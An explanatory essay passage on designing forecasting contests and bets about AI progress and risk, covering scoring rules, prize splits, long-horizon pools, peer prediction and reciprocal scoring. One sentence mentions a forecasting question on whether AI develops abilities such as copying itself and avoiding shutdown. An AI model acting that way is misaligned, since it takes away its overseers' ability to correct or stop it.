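*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for how many questions guarantee a good choice of winner. Suppose a contest has 100 entrants and the organiser wants to be 90% sure of picking someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. By these formulas, about 1,400 questions are enough if the highest score wins and everyone is honest, while the guarantee for ELF requires about 410,000. With 1,000 entrants, the first figure rises by a third and the second is 13 times as large. These guarantees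 cover the worst case, and many contests would need far fewer questions, but ELF's disadvantage grows quickly with the number of entrants.

Separate lotteries also guarantee honesty only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated. That is doubtful for AI, where faster progress than expected would affect many questions at once. Witkowski and colleagues have a version that works for related questions, in which the organiser effectively picks one question at random and holds a single lottery on it. The 2/n limit then applies however many questions there are.

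Frongillo and colleagues suggest a compromise that accepts slightly dishonest forecasts. The organiser still chooses the winner at random, but each entrant's odds depend on their total score and change gradually with it, so a small change in one forecast can't decide the contest. Forecasters then have no reason to report forecasts far from what they believe, and the number of questions needed grows with the number of entrants as slowly as in an ordinary contest.

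### WOMAC: scoring against the best of the crowd

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either kind of lottery, and they attribute this partly to the randomness. Few organisers would want the most accurate forecaster to lose the prize in a draw. Their own proposal, *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), has no lottery and is meant to remove the luck that comes from the outcomes themselves.

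Suppose an event had a 5% chance of happening, and it happened. On a Brier score where 1 is best, a forecaster who said 6% gets only 0.12, while one who said 50% gets 0.75. If the organiser could somehow work out that about 4% had been a reasonable forecast and scored both against that, they would get 0.9996 and 0.79 respectively.

WOMAC estimates the reasonable forecast from the other entrants. To score Mia on the first question of a contest, the organiser takes these steps:

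1. Wait until the questions have resolved, then set aside Mia's forecasts and the first question.
2. Use the remaining questions to find the combination of other people's forecasts that best matches the outcomes.
3. Apply that combination to the others' forecasts on the first question. This gives Mia's reference forecast.
4. Square the gap between Mia's forecast and the reference.

The organiser repeats this for every question and entrant, and the lowest total wins. Contests usually have more people than questions, which makes it hard to learn a separate weight for each person. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a simpler version, which uses the plain average forecast of the most accurate few percent of the other entrants as the reference.

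They tested this on two sets of old forecasts. One came from the 2023 contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), with 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. The other came from a competition run by IARPA, with 304 people and 58 questions. The researchers repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them, and checked how well those scores predicted people's squared errors on 10 other questions.

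WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores did in both datasets, though the gain was smaller in the IARPA data. Averaging roughly the top 5% worked best, but the exact cut-off mattered little. The number of entrants also mattered little once there were at least 100. The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, so WOMAC should be most useful in short contests, including AI contests with only a few dozen resolved questions.

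The tests can't show whether WOMAC makes people honest, because nobody in the old contests was competing under its rules. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. But their proof applies to an ideal contest that scores people against the true probability and assumes that forecasters' errors are independent of each other, and they have no such proof for WOMAC itself.

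People might try to guess what the top forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a problem, because the organiser selects those forecasters by their accuracy on real outcomes. This keeps bad forecasters out of the reference, but a person who knows something the good ones don't can still be penalised for reporting it. If Gwen says 50% because of her practice tests and the best of the other entrants all say 95%, her squared error against their forecasts is about 0.20 whether the system passes or fails. She could reduce this to almost nothing by copying them, so the scoring could discourage the forecasts that an organiser would most like to have.

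### How current tournaments divide the money

Metaculus gives each entrant a share of the fund proportional to the square of their total Peer score, a rule that lies between a pool and a winner-take-all contest. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that shares proportional to the total scores would have given everyone a very small prize. When Metaculus applied the squared rule to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the fund on average and the top ten received 73%. Under the previous rule, the best forecaster received 41% on average, and Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* reports that a single user sometimes took more than 90%.

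In a policy contest for students in late 2025, Metaculus offered $7,000 for accuracy, and the top five prizes that RAND announced were $927, $785, $774, $752 and $615. Because prizes depend on squared totals, these amounts imply that the winner's total was only about 9% higher than the runner-up's. Finishing first rather than second paid an extra $142, which is a much weaker reason to gamble than a single $7,000 prize.

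Squaring still rewards some risk-taking, and so does the rule that a negative total carries no penalty. Suppose exaggerating lowers an entrant's expected total by 30 points but raises its standard deviation, the typical swing due to luck, from 200 to 240. For a strong forecaster who expects a total of 600, this cuts the expected square of the total by about 4%. For an average forecaster who expects zero, it raises the expected payout by about 17%, if totals follow a bell curve and the other entrants' totals stay the same. Forecasters with little to contribute therefore have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

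Metaculus describes the rule as "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions, but AI questions can be too few and too closely related. If someone exaggerates towards fast progress on 30 unrelated questions, most of the luck cancels out, but if all 30 depend on the same thing, the swing in their total score can be more than five times as large. Metaculus partly addresses this by giving less weight to questions it considers highly correlated.

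More than 4,500 people entered the 2025 ACX contest, which had only 33 questions on AI and other subjects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*. Under the formula from Frongillo and colleagues, a contest would need about 2,100 questions to guarantee picking a good forecaster from that many honest entrants. The winner of a contest like ACX's is probably a good forecaster who was also lucky.

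The 2026 contest has the same drawback but a sensible deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* explains that the organisers divide the $10,000 fund using only the forecasts standing on 17 January. Forecasters therefore can't improve their chances of a prize later in the year by taking long shots when they are behind or copying the crowd when they are ahead.

Metaculus' tournaments for AI forecasting programs come closer to having enough questions. Each season has 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus also runs two-week contests with about 60 questions and a $1,000 fund. Many people win prizes, including 29 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* after the autumn 2025 season. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allows each developer only one program that can win prizes. Otherwise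 a developer could enter one program that exaggerates towards yes and another towards no, and win a prize with whichever did well.

Some contests pay only forecasters above a certain rank, which brings back part of the winner-take-all problem because anyone just below the cut-off has a reason to gamble. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, for a general contest in early 2026, limit prizes to the top 50 in each of two categories. Metaculus' standard rule creates a milder version of the same incentive, since it no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to people with higher scores.

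None of these rules can reward accuracy on a question that resolves after the organiser has paid the prizes. In December 2020, Metaculus launched a $50,000 tournament with 90 questions about AI, some of them long-term. Entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize, but Metaculus told them in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that their long-term answers would not affect their score or rank. They could therefore enter any number for those questions without hurting their chances of a prize, although Metaculus considered the long-term questions perhaps the most important in the tournament.

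## Can a pool reward forecasts that resolve only after many years?

A staked pool could reward accurate long-term forecasts, because the organiser would hold everyone's stakes until the questions resolved. But forecasters could be earning interest on that money elsewhere.

Dev, the 90% forecaster in the three-person example, expects to gain $2.95 on his $50 stake, or 5.9%. A savings account that pays 4% a year would earn him more than that in about a year and a half, and $24 in ten years.

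The pool could fail even sooner. Eva expects to gain only 4.7% of her stake, so she should choose the savings account if the question will take more than about 14 months to resolve. Without her, Dev's expected gain drops to 4.6%, so he should leave too, and Finn has nobody to bet against. Under WALLA, forgone interest reduces a participant's expected advantage by the same amount. If the others' stakes stayed the same, Dev's best stake would shrink as the wait got longer and reach zero at just under three years.

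The organiser can fix much of this by investing the stakes. At 4% a year, Dev's $50 grows to $74.01 in ten years, and his expected gain grows in proportion, from $2.95 to $4.37. He now expects to do better in the pool than in the savings account, however long the wait. But a 5.9% gain spread over ten years adds only about 0.6% a year, so Dev should still stay out if he can earn more than about 4.6% elsewhere. He also can't get his money back early.

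Delay changes who joins a pool and how much they stake, but it gives forecasters no reason to misreport. It reduces the present value of every gain and loss by the same proportion, so Dev still does best by reporting 90%. In a prediction market, however, delay distorts the forecast.

### Why long-dated market prices drift towards 50%

Suppose almost everyone agrees that an AI milestone has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 if the milestone doesn't arrive will pay 95 cents on average, but 95 cents in ten years is worth only 64 cents today, so nobody has a good reason to pay more than that. The contract that pays $1 if the milestone does arrive could therefore trade at up to 36 cents before anyone could profit by betting against it. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 30 cents, and a newspaper might report a 30%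 chance even though almost everyone still believes it is 5%.

The price of an unlikely event can be well above its true probability because betting against the event ties up much more money than betting on it. For a likely event, betting on it ties up more money, so the price can be well below the true probability.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in real prices. Markets close to expiry were reasonably well calibrated, but prices for distant events were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for contracts priced at 20 or 80 cents with more than 100 days to expiry.

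Traders also know less about distant events, so locked money might not be the cause. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to isolate the effect of locking up money by studying contracts on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. One example was a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, traders could buy a contract for about 96 cents that would pay $1 if he didn't. The price was probably about 4% below $1 because traders wanted compensation for locking up their money for most of a year, not because they thought the Second Coming had a 4% chance.

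Among these near-certain contracts, each extra year until settlement widened the gap between price and eventual payout by about 6 cents. The highest prices implied that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year. When Gebele and Matthes corrected for this, the effect of time shrank by 48% to 88%, depending on the return they assumed. They had left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which probably makes the original effect look too large, since long-dated contracts have more time to reverse. The correction also did little for overall accuracy. It cut the squared error by only 0.6% for contracts with more than 180 days left, because most of the error came from uncertainty about the outcome.

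Polymarket and its rival Kalshi now pay interest on some or all of the money traders have tied up. Maresca tested this policy on simulated markets in which ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 traded contracts on an event with a true chance of 5% or 95%. The copies could also put money into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a riskier one that averaged 10%.

| Time until the event | Interest on positions | Share of wealth in the market |
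|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 16.9% |
| 2 years | Yes | 61.6% |

The longer wait added only about 0.7 percentage points to the pricing error, far less than the 6 points theory predicted, and paying interest removed about 83% of this added error. The main benefit of interest was that it brought traders back. This is encouraging for pools, where low participation is the main problem caused by delay. But Maresca had dropped cautious traders from the experiment because they rarely bought contracts, and many AI experts may be cautious with their own money.

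### Payouts that lose their value

Interest doesn't help if the money is worth less to the forecaster by the time they win it. The winnings would be useless if AI had killed everyone, and an extra $50 would hardly matter if AI had made everyone rich.

This problem does affect honesty. Suppose a dollar is worth k times as much to a participant if the event happens as it is if the event doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is p then maximises the expected value of their Brier payout by reporting:

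Best report = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

When k is 1, the best report is p. But if someone thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe, after which money would be worth a tenth as much to them, their best report is 4%. If money would be worthless, they should report 0% whatever they believe. The organiser can't easily correct for this, because k differs between people. Someone who expects AI to take their job might value money more after that happens, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the chance.

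By the same formula, investing the stakes in shares could distort forecasts. If share prices would be twice as high if the milestone had arrived, then k is 2 for a participant who only cares about dollars. A participant who thinks the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving would do best to report 46%. Inflation-linked government bonds would probably distort forecasts less.

A long-running pool also needs someone to look after the money and settle the question. Intrade, the market that Page and Clemen studied, closed in 2013. A pool on whether AGI will arrive by 2050 would have to stay open for 24 years.

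People who make long bets try to set terms that deal with the long wait. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet, running until the end of 2044, between the economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The loser must adjust the payment for inflation. If either man dies first, nobody owes anything, but one of three named substitutes will still declare a winner. While both are alive, Caplan judges the bet himself. Karnofsky trusts him to be fair, but strangers in a pool would have less reason to trust a judge with money at stake.

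### Short timelines lose first

Questions about early dates resolve before questions about late ones. By 2031, everyone will know whether a forecast of AGI by 2030 was right, but a forecast of 2060 may still look reasonable.

Suppose two people each stake $100 a year on whether AGI will arrive that year. One always forecasts 10% and the other 2%. Under the Brier betting mechanism, the first person pays the second 48 cents each year that AGI doesn't arrive and receives $7.52 in the year it does. If 10% is right, the first person expects to gain 32 cents a year, but has a 59% chance of losing five years in a row.

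An organiser who weighted people by past results would then give less influence to the better forecaster. That forecaster would also get their only payment in the year AGI arrived, when money might be about to lose its value. Holding all the payments until a fixed final date would stop the organiser from reacting to the early losses, but it would lock up the money again.

### Paying one side in advance

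A bet on catastrophe can still reward the pessimist if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can spend the money before the catastrophe. In a bet announced on his blog, Caplan (2017) gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, however likely they think doom is, so the bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky warned against reading a strong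 view into it, and joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

The bet between Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo used the same structure with much more money. Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and would bring a roughly 90% chance of doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo (2024) describes the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation. The bet is still open, and the payment would be due in January 2028.

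Grilo compared this with investing in shares, which he expected to grow by 20% after inflation over the period. He therefore needed at least a 60% chance of full repayment, and he expected to get 90% of the money. For Colbourn, the terms amount to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Ignoring interest, he breaks even at a 50% chance of not having to repay, which is roughly the chance he gave in the comments. He also hoped that his investments would more than double if the world survived.

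Several commenters told Colbourn that he could do better with an ordinary loan. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk. He may have accepted worse terms for the publicity, so an observer can't infer a probability from those terms.

Colbourn has since made a similar bet with Caplan. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe Caplan an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan says nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since Yudkowsky did in 2017.

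Trust is the main obstacle to using advance payments in a pool. The pessimist benefits only if they can spend the money now, so asking them to set aside the repayment would remove the benefit. Colbourn considered offering his house as security but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An organiser who paid short-timeline forecasters in advance would have to collect from them years later, and those who had been most wrong might also be the least able to pay.

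### Settling against later forecasts

Another option is to pay out before anyone knows the answer, based on what people believe by then. Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, suggests a way for two people to do this. After five years, both privately report their new probabilities to someone they trust. Either can then end the bet, and the money goes to whoever was closer to the average of the two reports.

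For example, Omar and Pia each stake $100 on whether AGI will arrive by 2050. Omar bets yes, Pia bets no, and the even stakes imply a chance of 50%. Five years later, Omar puts the chance at 80% and Pia puts it at 50%. At the average of 65%, Omar's side of the bet is worth $30, so Pia pays him $30 and the bet ends.

If Omar claimed to be at 95%, he would raise the average by 7.5 points and his payment by $15. To prevent this, Besiroglu requires both people to accept follow-up bets at the probabilities they report. Pia could then bet against Omar at 95%, which he privately thinks is too high. If the follow-up bet is for $100, he expects to lose $15 on it, which cancels his gain. A smaller bet would leave him a reason to exaggerate. But the follow-up bet doesn't resolve until 2050 either, so the incentive to be honest still depends on money that people may have to lock up for decades.

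Money can also change hands when nobody has learned anything. Suppose Omar puts the probability at 80% and Pia at 40%, but they agree to bet at 50%. If neither changes their mind, the average after five years is 60%, and Pia owes Omar $20. A commenter raised this objection, and Besiroglu replied that favourable odds are an advantage in any bet. That is true, but the outcome of an ordinary bet eventually tests the bettor's belief.

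A pool could use the same idea by scoring everyone's forecasts against the group's average five years later. This would encourage participants to predict how opinion will change. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, but expects the average to be 40% in five years, would expect to score best by reporting 40%. Such peer-based scoring pays people for agreeing with other people's forecasts. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a very large forecasting system that would combine these scores with early indicators. They would label the results as provisional to separate them from scores based on facts, which seems wise. They have not yet tested the system.

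### Betting on nearer questions

Organisers can avoid the wait by paying for accuracy on questions that resolve soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using a group of early indicators, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the others. But questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with what people want to know. Rethink Priorities points out that forecasters must then work out which milestones predict the long-run answer, and how well.

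A good nearer-term question is one whose answer should change people's long-run forecasts a lot. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The institute asked both groups for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

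One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Individual participants did find more informative questions. For example, a question might have a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower someone's forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 6%, and a "no" would raise it to about 30%. But the two groups' best questions were mostly different. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI are among the easiest things to measure, but they did not seem to be strong candidates.

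A pool that pays on these questions also leaves the most important judgement unscored. Participants might say how likely METR is to find dangerous abilities, and how much such a finding would change their forecast for 2100. In 2030 the organiser could score only the first answer. A participant could earn money for predicting METR's findings while badly misjudging what they mean for the long run.

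The best-known bet on nearer AI milestones shows how this can happen. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post which gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline:

- more than 80% on every task in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge
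- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems
- more than 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used over 10³⁰ computing operations or hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher at close to human speed
- a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

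They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. They also offered to use a series of two-year contracts based on Besiroglu's method. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one.

Some commenters objected that the odds didn't test the claim in the original post. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger had to think there was more than a 75% chance of at least two milestones happening by 2030, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance might reasonably refuse the bet. Others complained about the long wait, since a $1,500 stake that wins $500 after eight years earns less than 4% a year, and the winner might not be alive by then.

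The wait was short. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid. AI systems have since met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones. Only the side betting that something will happen by a deadline can win before the deadline, so the people with long timelines lost first.

Barnett blamed much of the loss on the choice of milestones. After looking through the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, and at that point moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. After he conceded, he said his median date for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over about two years. He still thought AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it changed the world.

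## How can a forecast be scored when nobody can verify the outcome?

The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu lost could be settled early because the benchmark scores were public. No one can check whether a law that slowed AI development prevented a catastrophe, because we can't observe what would have happened without the law. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has an answer, but few of today's forecasters will be alive then to collect a payout.

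An organiser who wants to reward forecasts on such questions has to base payments only on how they compare with other people's forecasts. Honesty is then the best choice only if enough of the others are honest too. This loses the main advantage of the Brier betting mechanism, which makes honesty the best choice whatever the others report.

### Why paying people to agree fails

The simplest scheme rewards people for giving the same answer. In a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same label. The game is a cheap way to label pictures, but it doesn't reward expertise. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is. The example comes from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a critical review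 of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check.

The problem is worse when experts report probabilities. Suppose Rosa and Sam estimate the chance that a new law prevented a serious AI accident. Both start at 50%, and each then studies separate evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Rosa's evidence points to yes, so she now believes 80%. But Sam's evidence has a 32% chance of pointing to no, in which case he would say 20%, so on average she expects him to say 61%. If the organiser penalises her for the squared gap between their forecasts, she minimises her expected penalty by reporting 61% instead of the 80% she believes.

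Sam can work this out too. If he expects Rosa to say 61% or 39%, he should say 54% or 46%. Rosa should then move to 51% or 49%, and further adjustments bring them both to 50%, whatever their evidence shows. Other numbers would work equally well. If each expected the other to say 90% regardless of the evidence, both would say 90% and get a perfect score.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

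Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays Rosa for helping to predict Sam's answer. She says only yes or no. The organiser knows how reliable each person's evidence is, and so can calculate that a yes from Rosa implies a 68% chance that Sam will say yes, while a no implies 32%. The organiser then gives that forecast a Brier score based on Sam's actual answer. If Rosa's evidence points to yes and Sam is honest, she expects to score 0.78 for saying yes and 0.65 for saying no.

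But if both always say yes, they each score 0.90. According to Lehmann, when Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014, online workers who played a simple version repeatedly soon found this kind of loophole and settled on false reports that paid better. A control group paid a flat fee told the truth more often. The test favoured the flat fee, since players already knew the truth and could report it without effort.

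The organiser also needs to know what people believed before they saw any evidence. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets this information from the participants. They each give an answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser rewards accurate predictions and adds a score for the answer itself:

Answer score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

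The average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a large group answers the question about the law, and the law did work. About 80% of them will have evidence for yes. Those people predict that 68% of the group will say yes, and the rest predict 32%, so the average prediction is 58%. Yes is more common than predicted, so it scores 0.31, while no scores −0.62. Rosa can't be sure that the law worked, but she expects to score 0.13 for saying yes and −0.43 for saying no. Her honest answer has the higher expected score because evidence for an answer is also evidence that other people have found support for it. People who hold a view therefore expect it to be more common than others do.

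The method needs a large group and a short list of possible answers, so it can't directly collect a probability or a date. It also assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs. Lehmann describes how Zhou and colleagues used it to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% got a high score, as did those who predicted 51% or more, but those who predicted something in between got a negative score. No sensible measure of accuracy could rank the middle forecasts below those on both sides.

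Most experiments on the truth serum have tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give away real money donated 44% of their earnings. When the question was hypothetical, people said they would donate 77%, or 47% if they had been promised a reward for honesty. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works fairly reliably. It would work just as well if the researchers didn't use the truth serum to score the answers. The promise may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest.

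Choice-matching, a later variant, links the unverifiable answer to one that the organiser can check. For example, participants might say whether they expect AGI by 2040 and forecast next year's METR result. Each person's pay depends partly on how accurate the METR forecasts were among people who gave the same answer about AGI. Someone who expects slow progress should then say so, because others who gave that answer will seem to them likely to make better short-run forecasts. The method requires long-run views to correlate closely with short-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's search for near-term questions that would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together suggests that this correlation is weak for AI.

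### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits forecasters with good track records into two groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how rewarding forecasters for matching each other could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have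 to do it too. This reasoning depends on everyone who does the modelling reaching the same answer, and experts forecasting AI do not.

Forecasters may also know things that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. However, only about five would find it, and they would have to persuade many of their teammates to move the team's median much. An employee of an AI company may know things that nobody on the other team could find out.

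The main test of reciprocal scoring used questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers promised one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would get $100 each. In a second group, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes would go to people chosen at random. The table shows the median error in each group, on a scale where the third group's average is zero and lower is better.

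| Group | People | Error in best estimate | Error across five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring improved people's best estimates as much as ordinary scoring did. It did slightly but significantly worse across the five percentiles, but that measure is poor because it penalises the squared distance between the outcome and every percentile, which favours people who give narrow ranges.

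Lehmann's objection to the experiment is more serious. The participants were amateurs trying to match superforecasters, whose forecasts they could reasonably treat as close to the truth. The superforecasters were trying to predict real outcomes. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when two equally skilled groups have only each other to predict.

A second study did use two such groups, teams of about a dozen proven forecasters who worked separately. In the summer of 2020, they predicted how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. This is encouraging, but both teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news, and the scoring rewarded agreement. Their forecasts of deaths without any new policy were much too low. The median forecast for 2020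 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### Reciprocal scoring with AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Its participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks, gave their own forecasts and predicted those of both groups.

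Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's opinions.

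People with high reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the best-scoring fifth of experts gave 0.24%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.38% and 0.088%. Using reciprocal scores as weights would therefore have lowered the combined forecast a lot, partly because of just five experts.

The tournament's short-run questions provide a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. These results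 give little reason to think that the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores came from knowing more about AI.

In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard. They recommend pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. That seems a reasonable way to keep people engaged, as long as nobody treats the feedback as a measure of accuracy.

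### The self-resolving market

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose comparing each forecaster with someone who has seen more evidence. Their market works like this:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds a new one.
2. After every forecast, a random draw decides whether the market stops.
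3. The last few participants get a flat fee.
4. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, treating the final forecast as the truth.

If the previous forecast was p, the participant says q and the final forecast is r, the payment is:

Payment = r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the organiser pays $100 per point and Rosa moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she gains $16.70. If it returns to 50%, she loses $8.72. People who repeat the previous forecast get nothing because they haven't improved on it. This removes much of the incentive to agree on an uninformative answer.

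The random stop protects the final forecast. Whoever makes it decides what everyone else earns, but they don't know that they are last. With a 2% chance of stopping after each forecast, the market has 50 participants on average. If the last ten get the flat fee, each participant has an 18% chance of being one of them.

The flat fee deals with a subtler incentive. Two forecasts that agree on 95% earn more under this formula than two that agree on 70%, so Rosa might exaggerate to make later participants more certain. Her influence fades as others add their own evidence. If everyone's evidence is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula shows that 21 later participants are enough to guarantee that Rosa can't move the final forecast she expects more than one percentage point from her own belief. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the guarantee needs 149. A dozen AI experts would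 be too few for the guarantee in either case, though fewer participants than it requires might be enough in practice.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each participant's best choice if the others are honest, under these assumptions:

- Everyone starts from the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence.
- Given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
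- Participants are rational and care only about their expected payment.
- Others can work out what evidence a person has from the forecast they give.
- Everyone has some useful evidence, and nobody has decisive evidence.
- Each person takes part only once.

AI experts don't seem to start from the same beliefs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters in the XPT moved the other side's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. Rational people with the same starting beliefs who keep exchanging forecasts should eventually agree. Without shared starting beliefs, participants have to guess whose outlook the final forecaster will have. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1%, but thinks the final forecast is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, does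 best by reporting 10.5%.

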